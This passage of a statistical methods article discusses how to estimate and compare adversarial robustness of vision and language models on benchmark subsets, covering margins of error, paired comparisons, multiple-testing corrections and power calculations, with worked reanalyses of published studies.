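Schlarmann and colleagues measured robust scores for their vision-language models on 500 random images per dataset and clean scores on all available samples. Their main results table puts the two scores side by side, so readers will naturally subtract one from the other. Because the full clean score has almost no sampling error, the difference has essentially the same margin of error as the robust score. Using the clean results for the same 500 images would have allowed the more precise methods.

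The next table shows what the missing results would have been worth on VQAv2, a set of questions about images. The model is LLaVA, with its image encoder replaced by one of the hardened versions of CLIP. The calculation assumes worst-case scoring and treats each answer as right or wrong, although VQAv2 also gives partial credit.

| Encoder and attack limit | Clean score, all samples | Attacked score, 500 images | Margin, unmatched subtraction | Margin, drop on the same 500 | Margin, scaled survival rate |
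|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA trained at 4/255, attack at 2/255 | 63.2 | 41.0 | ±4.3 | ±3.6 | ±3.3 |
| FARE trained at 2/255, attack at 2/255 | 71.7 | 34.9 | ±4.2 | ±4.2 | ±3.7 |
| FARE trained at 2/255, attack at 4/255 | 71.7 | 23.0 | ±3.7 | ±4.4 | ±3.5 |

Measuring the drop on the same 500 images is clearly better only in the top row, where most correct answers survive the attack. In the bottom row, about a third survive, and the unmatched subtraction is more precise. Scaling the survival rate is the most precise method in every row, but it requires the clean result for each attacked image. The full clean run presumably included those 500 images, so publishing their clean accuracy would have required no extra evaluation, and it would have shown whether they were unusually easy or hard.

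The survival rate doesn't apply to the captioning results, which use the similarity score CIDEr. A regression of attacked scores on clean scores can replace the survival rate there. CIDEr gives more weight to words that are rare in the reference captions. If the software calculates those weights from the images it is scoring, a score on 500 images is not on quite the same scale as a score on thousands.

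### How far real subsets were from the full set

Nie and colleagues tested their random subset of 512 images by attacking 25 existing classifiers on it and comparing the results with those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of hardened image classifiers. They report that most gaps were under 1.5 points and conclude that the subset is an effective substitute for the whole test set. In their tables, 16 of the 25 gaps were under 1.5 points and the largest was 3.0.

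These gaps are about as large as sampling error predicts. With 512 of 10,000 images and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is 2.1 points, so roughly half of all gaps should be under 1.5 points. For one ImageNet classifier, robust accuracy was 31.06% on the subset and 29.22% on the leaderboard, a gap of 1.8 points, which is slightly less than one standard error. The comparison therefore supports the standard error formula but gives no reason to think that an estimate from 512 images is more precise than the formula implies.

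The 25 gaps are also far from independent, because the classifiers for each benchmark were tested on the same images. In 10 of the 11 CIFAR-10 comparisons where the attack limited the change to each pixel, robust accuracy was higher on the subset than on the full test set. Across all 11, the subset figure was higher by an average of 1.2 points. The subset was probably a little easier than the full test set under that attack. If DiffPure benefits from those images as much as the other classifiers did, its robust accuracy of 70.6% on the subset corresponds to about 69.4% on the full set. This adjustment is rough, since a defence that works differently may fail on different images.

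Three pairs of classifiers with the same architecture swapped places, although Nie and colleagues also write that the relative performance of the methods stayed the same. The classifiers in each pair were only 0.1 to 0.7 points apart on the leaderboard, so sampling error could easily reverse their order.

For ImageNet, the leaderboard figures appear to come from a subset. Tables in the DiffPure paper and in Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, contain clean and robust leaderboard scores for six ImageNet classifiers. All 12 scores are multiples of 0.02 points, the value of one image in a set of 5,000. If the leaderboard used all 50,000 validation images, each score would be equally likely to end in an odd or even digit, and the chance of all 12 ending in an even digit would be about 1 in 4,000. With 5,000 images, the 29.22% would have a margin of about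 ±1.2 points as an estimate for the full validation set, so the 512-image result would be compared with a better estimate rather than the exact figure.

A less representative subset appears in work on randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of each image. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy of three versions of the defence on 200, 500 and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The perturbation size was zero, so these accuracies show how representative the images were without an attack. The table gives the results for their own method, averaged over three training runs.

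| Noise level | 200 images | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 78.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| 0.25 | 72.6% | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| 0.5 | 64.0% | 65.9% | 67.9% |
| 1.0 | 49.3% | 50.5% | 51.5% |

Across the three versions and four noise levels, accuracy on the 200 images was 1.8 to 6.6 points below the full figure, with an average gap of 3.4. On the 500 images it was 0.6 to 2.0 points below, with an average gap of 1.2. The expected standard errors are about 3 points for 200 images and 2 points for 500, so most of the gaps are individually unremarkable. They are all in the same direction because the same images were used for every version and noise level. Lyu and colleagues put the shortfall of the smaller subset at about 2 points, which is closer to its average gap from the 500 images (2.2 points) than to its average gap from all 10,000 (3.4 points).

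The published standard deviations cover only the variation between training runs, so they don't show how far a subset result may be from the full-benchmark figure. At the lowest noise level, accuracy on 200 images had a standard deviation of 0.7 points but was 4.9 points below the full figure.

Lyu and colleagues made this comparison because their baseline results were lower than those published by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who developed the standard form of randomized smoothing in 2019. They report that the 2019 paper describes certification on the full CIFAR-10 test set, while the released code uses 500 images. If that code produced the published results, readers of the paper would assume there was no sampling error relative to the full test set, even though an accuracy of 60% would have a margin of about ±4.2 points.

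### Predicting attack results from the model's confidence

The clean run shows whether each answer was right and also gives the image classifier's score for each class, called a logit. The classifier chooses the class with the highest logit, and the logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits. If a small margin reliably indicates that a small disturbance can change the prediction, researchers can predict which images an attack would break without running the attack.

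Ngnawé and colleagues call a classifier margin-consistent if ranking images by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by the smallest disturbance that changes the prediction. They estimated that smallest disturbance for each CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test image with an attack designed to find it. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Most of the hardened classifiers scored between about 0.7 and 0.85.

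Their method for estimating robust accuracy has three steps:

1. Attack 500 random images and record which ones a disturbance within the limit can break.
2. Find the logit margin that works best as a cutoff between broken and robust images, so that the predicted robust accuracy on the 500 is as close as possible to the observed one.
3. Run the classifier once on every test image, without an attack, and count the images that it classifies correctly with a logit margin above the cutoff.

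With 300 attacked images, the average error over ten random subsets was below 2 points for most classifiers. This is not much better than the plain robust accuracy of 300 random images, which by the standard formula would miss the full figure by 2.1 to 2.3 points on average, for accuracies between 30% and 55%. Some of the remaining error does not come from sampling. Even with all 10,000 images, robust accuracy calculated from the estimated smallest disturbances differed from the result of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, by an average of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

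The method failed for two CIFAR-10 classifiers, where the rank correlations were only 0.28 and 0.43. Both classifiers were trained with methods designed to move the decision boundary away from the training images, so good results for older defences don't guarantee good results for a new one. The choice of cutoff may have contributed to the failure, because Ngnawé and colleagues consider only cutoffs that flag at least 80% of the breakable images. With a weak predictor, such a cutoff also flags many robust images, which makes the estimated robust accuracy too low. The rank correlation changed little with the number of attacked images, so researchers can check it on their own 500 images before relying on the method.

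A safer approach uses the predictions but corrects them with the attack results:

estimate = predicted robust share of the full benchmark + (observed − predicted robust share of the subset)

Suppose the logit margins predict that 62% of all images and 64% of the 500 attacked images are robust, but only 60% of the 500 survive the attack. The full-benchmark estimate is then 62 + (60 − 64) = 58%. If the cutoff is fixed in advance, for example on separate images, this estimate is unbiased even when the predictions are poor.

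The quality of the predictions affects only the margin. The paired formula gives this margin when predicted and observed results replace clean and attacked ones. If the predictions are wrong for 50 of the 500 images, equally often in each direction, the margin for a large benchmark is √50/500 × 1.96, or ±2.8 points. If they are wrong for 175, it is ±5.2 points, which is wider than the ±4.3 from the attack results alone, so the researchers would see that the predictions were not worth using.

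Confidence can also guide the choice of items to attack. In the example with 80% clean accuracy and a 75% survival rate, suppose the clean-correct items divide into two equal groups, a high-confidence group in which 95% survive and a low-confidence group in which 55% do. Attacking 250 random items from each group reduces the margin for robust accuracy from ±3.0 to ±2.7 points. Attacking 152 from the high-confidence group and 348 from the low-confidence group reduces it to ±2.5, because results in the low-confidence group vary more. The two groups must still be weighted equally in the survival rate, because a plain average over the 500 attacked items would put robust accuracy at about 54% instead of 60%.

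### Items selected to predict clean scores

Some methods shorten a benchmark by choosing items that were informative for earlier models. A typical method uses those models' per-item results to group items that the same models tend to get right or wrong. It then keeps one or a few items from each group and weights them by the group's size. tinyBenchmarks (2024) applied this idea to language models and reduced MMLU to about 100 questions.

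A set selected in this way may be a poor choice for an attack study. An item that every model answers correctly doesn't help measure differences in clean accuracy, so there is little reason to keep many such items. But these items may behave very differently from one another under attack.

Suppose 60% of a benchmark's items are easy and 40% are hard. Without an attack, the model always answers the easy items correctly and gets the hard ones right half the time, so its clean accuracy is 80%. Under attack, it gets 80% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones right, so its robust accuracy is 60%. A selection method picks 5 easy and 95 hard items and weights each group by its share of the benchmark. The table compares the calculated standard errors with those of a plain random sample, assuming the selected items are otherwise typical of their groups.

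| 100 items | Standard error of clean accuracy (points) | Standard error of robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 5 easy and 95 hard items, weighted | 2.1 | 10.9 |

The selection halves the error in clean accuracy but more than doubles the error in robust accuracy, because five items have to represent 60% of the benchmark. The selected items may also be atypical, which would bias the estimate, as with hand-picked questions.

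Validating a selected set for robust accuracy requires attack results on items outside it. Researchers could attack a few models on the full benchmark and compare each model's robust accuracy with the estimate from the selected items alone. The test is convincing only for models that were not used to select the items, and it should cover the same kinds of attack and defence as the planned study. If attacking every item takes too much compute, a random sample can serve as the reference, although its own sampling error limits how small a bias the comparison can detect.

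Another option is to choose items with unequal but known probabilities. If item i has probability πᵢ of being attacked, attack result yᵢ and predicted result fᵢ, the full-benchmark figure can be estimated as:

estimate = (1/N) × (Σ fᵢ over all items + Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ over attacked items)

Dividing by πᵢ, the probability of selecting item i, compensates for items that were unlikely to be picked, so poor predictions widen the interval without biasing the estimate. This works only if every item has some chance of selection and the predictions don't use the attack result they are meant to predict. A fixed list of 100 selected items fails the first condition because every other item has a selection probability of zero.

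Some methods also provide confidence intervals for this setting. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, cites Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), which treats the benchmark as a finite population. Huang's own study addresses a related problem by revealing completed results from AI agent benchmarks a part at a time and checking whether the partial results would have led to the same conclusion about which of two systems is better. None of these results involve attacks, but researchers with complete attack results for several models could validate a subset in the same way.

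Huang counts a partial run as sufficient if it gives the wrong answer in at most 5% of cases in each direction, rarely reaches a conclusion before covering every group of tasks, and leaves at most 25% of comparisons undecided. The last condition matters because a method can achieve a low error rate by deciding only the easy cases. When any difference in the final score counted, a partial run needed 15% of the tasks for AppWorld, 25% for tau-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough, mainly because too many comparisons remained undecided.

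The finite-population correction helps explain the high figure for SWE-bench Verified. With 450 of its 500 tasks, the correction is 0.32, and an accuracy of 60% has a margin of ±1.4 points, or about seven tasks. That is precise enough for most uses of a single score, but may not be enough to rank two systems that differ by one task. When Huang required a lead of 5 or 10 points instead of any lead, fewer tasks were also sufficient for SWE-bench Lite.

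## Comparing models, attacks and defences on the same subset

A subset with too many easy items raises the score of every model tested on it. Subtracting one model's score from another's removes the error they share, so a ranking can be more reliable than the scores in it. The size of this improvement depends on whether the models tend to fail on the same items.

### The difference between two drops

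Suppose researchers attack models A and B on the same 500 items and use worst-case scoring. A loses 100 items, a drop of 20 points, and B loses 80, a drop of 16. To compare the drops, the researchers subtract B's loss from A's on each item. The result is 1 if only A lost the item, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The average of these differences is the gap between the drops. If only A lost u items and only B lost v, the paired formula for a single drop applies with these counts:

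standard error of the gap = √(u + v − (u − v)²/n)/n

The two drops don't determine u and v. The table gives calculated margins for different numbers of items that both models lost.

| Lost by both | Only by A | Only by B | Correlation between losses | 95% margin of the 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | −0.22 | ±5.2 |
| 16 | 84 | 64 | 0 | ±4.8 |
| 53 | 47 | 27 | 0.50 | ±3.4 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.87 | ±1.7 |

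If the two models' losses are unrelated, the gap is 4 ± 4.8 points, which includes zero. If the losses correlate at 0.5, the gap is 4 ± 3.4 points, which excludes zero. Readers can't tell which case applies when a paper reports only the two drops, but they could if it also reported how many items both models lost.

When an attack can also turn wrong answers into correct ones, a model's score on an item can change by −1, 0 or 1, so the difference between two models' changes ranges from −2 to 2. Researchers then calculate the standard error of the mean difference by dividing the standard deviation of the per-item differences by √n.

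Checking whether two intervals overlap does not settle a comparison, though readers often do this. A's drop has an interval from 16.5 to 23.5 points and B's from 12.8 to 19.2, and intervals this wide overlap whenever the gap between the two drops is below about 6.7 points. A proper test of the difference requires a gap of only 4.8 points if the losses are independent, and 3.4 if they correlate at 0.5.

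The opposite mistake is to conclude that two models differ because only one has a significant drop. If A drops by 5 ± 3 points and B by 2 ± 3, only A's interval excludes zero. But if the errors are independent, the difference between the drops is 3 ± 4.2 points, an interval that includes zero.

Comparing two attacks on one model is simpler because the clean score is the same for both, so the gap between the drops equals the gap between the robust accuracies. For example, on the 285 MMLU questions, Qwen2-7B was 7 points less accurate under word replacements than under character-level edits. If those questions were a random sample and the two sets of results were independent, this gap would have a margin of error of ±8.1 points and would not be significant. With a random sample, it would become significant if the correlation between the two sets of results exceeded about 0.26, which is plausible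 for two attacks on the same questions.

### When the shared error does not cancel

When models are tested on different items, variation in item difficulty doesn't cancel out of the comparison. For example, a paper may compare its own defence on 500 images with a figure copied from another paper that used a different 500. If both robust accuracies are near 60%, the gap between them has a margin of about ±6.1 points.

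Models with different weaknesses also share less sampling error. One classifier may fail on blurry images and another on cluttered ones, so a subset with too many blurry images lowers only the first one's measured accuracy. If the researchers drew the items at random, the formula accounts for this, because a low correlation widens the margin. Nie and colleagues' claim that relative performance held on their 512 images is therefore more reliable for classifiers with very different accuracies than for the close pairs that changed order.

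A non-random subset can reverse a ranking. Suppose an attack lowers model A's accuracy by 10 points on easy items and 30 on hard ones, and model B's by 20 points on easy items and 10 on hard ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, A drops by 20 points and B by 15. On a subset with 80% easy items, A drops by 14 and B by 18.

Selecting questions based on one model's answers causes a similar problem. Shah and Ozgur kept questions because GPT-5 couldn't reliably answer them from memory. Another model may know some of those answers, which would give it an advantage in a comparison.

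The attack can also bias the comparison. If researchers search for damaging edits on model A and then reuse the edited questions on model B, A will usually look weaker, since the search targeted its mistakes. In a fair comparison of defences, researchers run a separate search against each one, with the same limits and the same amount of computation.

### Testing many models and perturbations

A study that compares several models under several perturbations can involve dozens of significance tests. If none of the tested effects exist, 35 tests at the 5% level would give 1.75 false positives on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 83%.

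Holm's correction keeps that chance at or below 5%, even when the tests are correlated. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Only the results before that point count as significant. The older Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/m, so it never gives more significant results than Holm's and sometimes gives fewer.

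Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, ran 35 such tests. They added one word to the end of each of 900 questions and compared the accuracy of seven language models with and without it. The word was polite, random, or toxic at one of three levels. Most of the changes in accuracy were decreases. In their table, 24 of the 35 changes are significant at the 5% level, and 18 remain significant after Holm's correction is applied to the published test statistics. Polite words significantly reduced the accuracy of four models before the correction and two after it.

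The main pattern still holds, but it may depend on the tests limiting answers to one token. Shimgekar and colleagues report that the effects were smaller and mostly not significant when the models could answer freely.

They also report that in four of the seven models, accuracy falls further as the words become more toxic. The 35 tests don't check this, because they compare each drop with zero and not with the other drops. For GPT-5-nano, the drops were 1.8, 2.3 and 2.7 points at the three toxicity levels, each with a standard error of about 0.7. The 0.9-point gap between the lowest and highest levels would be significant only if the correlation between those two drops were above about 0.77.

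The evidence from all seven models together is stronger. If the level made no difference, the three drops would appear in increasing order one time in six, and at least four of seven independent models would show this pattern only about 2% of the time. But all the models answered the same questions, so their errors are probably correlated and the true probability is likely higher.

### Which GSM-Symbolic drops survive

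Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on the original questions behind GSM-Symbolic and on variants of them. For 21 models, accuracy on the originals was above the centre of the scores on the variant sets, often by more than one standard deviation. One standard deviation is a weak criterion, because a single random draw from a normal distribution is at least that far above the centre about 16% of the time.

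*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post in the blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference, re-examines these results with significance tests. At the 5% level, three models did significantly worse on the variants (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2), one did significantly better (Llama3-8b), and 21 showed no significant difference. If there were no real effects, 25 tests would still produce about one significant result by chance on average, and the post does not correct for this.

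The tests probably also missed real differences. The original paper had no results for individual questions, so the post uses Fisher's exact test, which treats the original questions and their variants as unrelated samples. If a model is right 80% of the time and results from the same template correlate at 0.5, the margin of error on the drop in accuracy is ±7.9 points without pairing and would be about ±5.6 with pairing by template.

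Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models, which made the paired comparison possible. They fitted a logistic regression that gives each template its own difficulty, then refitted it 2,000 times on templates drawn with replacement. Eight models showed a significant change when tested one by one. Three of these, Phi-2, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and Llama-3-8B, were among the four that the earlier post identified.

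Eight of the 20 tests were significant before Holm's correction. Długosz and colleagues applied the correction across models but also reported uncorrected p-values, because they were mainly interested in how individual models fail. If there were no real effects, about one of the 20 tests would be significant by chance, so eight is good evidence that some models are affected but weaker evidence about any particular model.

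A significant drop doesn't establish its cause either. The variants contain larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. The blog post reaches a similar conclusion from one published template, estimating that Phi-3.5-mini would complete all the arithmetic correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original question. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although one template isn't enough to determine how much of the drop arithmetic explains.

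Długosz and colleagues then tested the eight models with four other prompt formats. For five of the models, the change was not significant with any of these formats. This may mean that these models depend on the original format, but the effect was likely to weaken somewhat anyway, because models selected for a significant result tend to have results inflated by chance, and a new test removes part of that inflation.

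### What pooling across models adds

A drop too small to detect in any single model can be detectable across several. Because related models don't provide independent evidence, the blog post uses one model from each of seven families, with the largest models in one set and the smallest in another. It then applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to each set, which ranks the changes by absolute size and compares the total rank of the drops with that of the gains.

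The two-sided p-values are 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest, which is weak evidence of a general decline. With seven models, the lowest p-value the test can give is 2/2⁷, or 0.016, which occurs when all seven change in the same direction.

Both sets reach that minimum on GSM-NoOp, a version of the questions with irrelevant clauses added. Each of the 25 models also did significantly worse on it when tested separately. These drops therefore remain significant in the re-analysis, while most of the drops from changing names and numbers do not, at least for individual models.

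Pooling has a limit because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If the numbers in those questions happened to be easy, every model's drop would be too large. This shared error cancels when researchers subtract one model's drop from another's, but it remains when they average the drops. For M models whose errors have equal size and correlation r, averaging multiplies the standard error by:

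√((1 + (M − 1)r)/M)

With seven models and r = 0.5, the standard error of the average is only 24% smaller than that of a single model. If the errors were independent, it would be 62% smaller. The Wilcoxon test treats the models as independent, so its p-values may be too low for a claim about new questions.

### The largest of several drops

Researchers who try several perturbations often report the most damaging one. Its measured drop tends to be too large, because picking the largest drop favours perturbations whose measured drops chance has inflated. The table shows this bias for equally damaging perturbations with a true drop of 20 points on 500 items, assuming worst-case scoring and approximately normal errors.

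| Perturbations tried | Bias in standard errors, independent | Bias in points, independent | Bias in points, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

With ten independent perturbations, the largest measured drop would average 22.8 points instead of 20. This bias is smaller if the perturbations are tested on the same items, and almost disappears if one perturbation is clearly stronger than the rest. The same bias makes the best-scoring of several defences look better than it is.

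The remedy is to choose the perturbation on one set of items and report the drop it causes on another. A researcher with 500 items could use 200 for choosing and 300 for reporting, which widens the margin of error from ±3.5 to ±4.5 points. To use all the items, the researcher can split them in half, choose on each half, measure on the other and average the two results. The estimate then applies to the perturbations chosen, which may not be the most damaging ones.

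Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report largest drops of this kind in *Brittlebench*. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, altering each question in ways meant to preserve its meaning, such as typos, added quotation marks and paraphrases. They sorted these changes into four groups and reported the largest average drop in each.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the three kinds of paraphrase changed average accuracy by −0.08, −0.38 and +0.07 points. The reported drop is the largest of these, 0.38, while the average drop is 0.13. Word-level changes, such as typos and extra spaces, caused drops of 0.2 to 6.5 points, so most of the variation between them is probably real. However, there are six kinds of word-level change and only three kinds of paraphrase, so the word-level group has more chances to produce a large maximum.

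### What the Brittlebench intervals cover

Romanou and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling their six benchmarks with replacement 10,000 times. For word-level changes, GPT-5's drop was 9.3 points, with an interval from 4.1 to 17.2. The interval estimates how much the average drop might change with a different choice of similar benchmarks, but not with different questions from the same six.

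The second kind of uncertainty can be much smaller. With a true drop of 9 points on every benchmark and 500 random items from each, the average drop would have a margin of error of about ±1.0 points under worst-case scoring. The published interval is wider mainly because the drops differ between benchmarks.

The interval may still be too narrow for its purpose. Six benchmarks are too few to show reliably how much benchmarks vary, and a bootstrap interval from six values is typically about 30% narrower than the standard interval for such a small sample. The researchers also selected six widely used benchmarks rather than drawing a random sample from a larger collection.

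GPT-5's interval overlaps with the one for Claude Opus 4.5, which runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points. As with items, the overlap doesn't show which model lost more points. Since both models were tested on the same six benchmarks, it is better to resample the six differences between their drops.

Romanou and colleagues also found that a single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Any swap counts, even between models that were almost tied, so their rank correlations give a better idea of the size of the changes. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation between rankings before and after a perturbation ranged from 0.63 for added line breaks to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six gives a correlation of 0.94, so some perturbations barely changed the order and others changed it considerably.

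The 63% would be easier to interpret if compared with the rate of swaps caused by sampling alone. If two models are truly 2 points apart and the measured gap has a standard error of 2 points, a new random subset would put them in the wrong order about 16% of the time. Six models form 15 pairs, so at least one swap could be common even without any perturbation.

### Results for subgroups

A margin of error that is acceptable for 500 items becomes very wide when researchers divide the items into groups. MMLU has 57 subjects, so 500 questions average about nine per subject. With nine questions, a 20-point drop has a standard error of 13 points.

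Suppose the true drop is 20 points in every subject and the study uses worst-case scoring. By the binomial distribution, about eight of the 57 subjects would show no drop, and about five would show a drop of 44 points or more. A table of these results would make the model look robust in some subjects and fragile in others, although all the differences would be due to chance.

Broader groups are more informative. Four groups of 125 questions would each have a margin of about ±7 points. Researchers should choose the groups before seeing the results, since searching for the worst group afterwards creates the same bias as picking the largest drop.

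If separate figures for each subject are necessary, researchers can move them towards the overall average, a method called shrinkage:

adjusted drop = overall drop + w × (subject's drop − overall drop), where w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true drops across subjects, and SE is the standard error for one subject. If τ is 5 points and SE is 13, w is about 0.13. A subject with a measured drop of 56 points then gets an adjusted drop of about 25, because most of its distance from the average is probably noise.

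### How many tasks support the same decision

A researcher may only need to know which of two systems is better. In Huang's replays of completed agent benchmarks, the main decision rule resamples the differences between two systems on each task revealed so far. The rule allows the conclusion that one system leads by more than a chosen threshold, or that it doesn't, only if at most 5% of the resamples give the opposite result. Each group of tasks, such as those from one software repository, must also be represented roughly in proportion to its size.

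The table shows the smallest share of tasks that met Huang's targets for errors, coverage and undecided comparisons, and the approximate number of tasks calculated from that share.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Any lead | Lead over 5 points | Lead over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 15% (88) | 15% (88) | 15% (88) |
| tau-bench | 278 | 25% (70) | 30% (83) | 35% (97) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 496 | 90% (446) | 90% (446) | 90% (446) |
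| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | more than 95% | 55% (165) | 35% (105) |

On AppWorld, 88 tasks were enough for most decisions, even though a single score of 60% would have a margin of about ±9 points. Imprecise scores can still be used to compare systems when the scores are far apart and the systems are tested on the same tasks.

The rule met the error target on SWE-bench Verified with a quarter of the tasks and a threshold of zero, but it left 94% of comparisons undecided. Close scores can explain only part of this, because 54 of the 78 pairs of systems were more than 10 points apart. The requirement to cover every repository probably delayed many decisions. On SWE-bench Lite, relaxing that requirement by one task per repository made 75% of the tasks enough to detect any lead.

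Choosing tasks by cost was less successful. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 12% of the total cost, but never covered the benchmark's three domains properly. When a decision was required, results on this subset failed to show four of the five leads of more than 5 points. Attack studies run a similar risk if they start with items that are quick to attack, such as short questions, because models may differ less on those than on the rest.

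## Deciding how many items to attack

The number of items a study needs depends on what it has to show. In the example where an attack on 500 items turns 130 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, accuracy drops by 20 points. About 60 items would be enough to detect a drop this large four times out of five, but measuring it to within 3 points would take about 1,200. Showing that a second defence cuts the drop from 20 points to 16 would take about 700 items under worst-case scoring if the two models' losses correlate at 0.5, and about 1,400 if they are unrelated. So 500 items are more than enough to show that accuracy falls, but too few to measure the drop that precisely or to compare the defences.

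### What more items buy

The table gives calculated half-widths of 95% confidence intervals for an accuracy of 50%, where the intervals are widest. The last column shows how much compute the attack would take with GCG, which searches for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. At its default settings, GCG takes 256,000 forward passes through the model per prompt, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025).

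| Items attacked | 95% half-width at 50% accuracy (points) | Forward passes with GCG |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | 26 million |
| 200 | ±6.9 | 51 million |
| 500 | ±4.4 | 128 million |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | 256 million |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | 1.3 billion |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | 2.6 billion |

The margins are a fifth smaller at 80% or 20% accuracy than at 50%. The 50% margins also apply roughly to an accuracy drop when about a quarter of the items are discordant, meaning that the model gets them right in only one of the two evaluations being compared.

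Beyer and colleagues recommend a small, predefined split for trying out ideas and the full benchmark for main claims. They object that every team picks its own subset, often without documenting it, so a fair comparison requires rerunning all the earlier methods. A published random subset would solve most of that problem with less computation than the full benchmark, if its margin of error is small enough for the claim. Even the full benchmark is a small sample when the claim is about new prompts, because the common sets of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500 items.

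### Power and the minimum detectable drop

To test whether a drop exists at all, researchers plan for statistical power, the probability that the test detects a true drop of a given size. The usual target is 80%, and the smallest true drop that the test would detect with that probability is the minimum detectable drop.

This drop is larger than the margin of error. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true drop is exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all estimates fall short, so the power is only 50%. For 80% of the estimates to pass, the true drop has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Miller turns this into a formula for the number of items:

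n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two success probabilities. As before, σ² is the variance from randomness in the answers, and K is the number of answers per item. A and B are two models in Miller's paper, but they can also be one model with and without an attack.

In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions when the answers have no randomness and ω² is 1/9. The 1/9 comes from the worked example of paired scores that appears to contain a mistake, and with the corrected value of 1/12 the formula gives 727. Since the inputs are invented, this hardly affects Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

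For right-or-wrong scores with one answer per item, the whole bracket equals q − δ², where q is the share of discordant items. For small drops δ² is negligible, which leaves two simple formulas:

n ≈ 7.85 × q/δ²

minimum detectable drop ≈ 2.80 × √(q/n)

With 500 items, the smallest detectable drop is about 4 points if 10% of the items are discordant and 5.6 points if 20% are. The next table gives the number of items needed to detect smaller and larger drops.

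| True drop to detect | 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 440 | 870 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 160 | 310 | 630 |

If the items come in clusters, these numbers must be multiplied by the design effect. Sampling several answers per question reduces the number of questions needed. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

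A claim about the published benchmark alone also needs fewer items, because of the finite-population correction. If the formula gives n items for an unlimited supply, a benchmark of N items needs n × N/(N − 1 + n). If 10% of items are discordant, detecting a 3-point drop on GSM8K's 1,319 questions would take about 525 questions instead of 870.

When two models are compared under worst-case scoring, q is the share of items that exactly one of them loses. Models that fail on the same items have a low q, so comparing them takes fewer items. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. Those are clean scores, and the correlation between losses under attack could be quite different. The summary also suggests using the formula to choose the size of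 a random subsample, or to decide that a benchmark is too small to be worth running.

### Finding the discordant rate

The formula needs a value for q before the study begins. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) mainly suggests taking q from results on validation data or from earlier published comparisons. The paper tested the validation method on 144 models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and found that the rate at which two models agreed on the validation questions correlated at 0.99 with the rate on the test questions. An attack study could similarly take q from an earlier attack on the same benchmark if the item-by-item results were published.

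Otherwise the researchers can run a pilot. Suppose they attack 100 random items and 20 are discordant. For a 3-point drop, the formula gives about 1,740 items. But the Wilson interval for 20 out of 100 runs from 13% to 29%, which corresponds to about 1,160 to 2,520 items. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises adding a margin for this uncertainty.

The pilot has to use the attack at full strength, since a weaker one will usually change fewer answers. With clustered data, Miller recommends drawing whole clusters. Researchers can keep the pilot items in the final sample if they set its size using only the total number of discordant items, not how many were lost or gained. McNemar's test then remains valid because, if the attack has no real effect, each change is still equally likely to be a loss or a gain.

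It is better to set δ to the smallest drop that would change somebody's decision, such as whether to deploy a defence, than to the drop measured in this pilot. The pilot's estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is too large to plan around.

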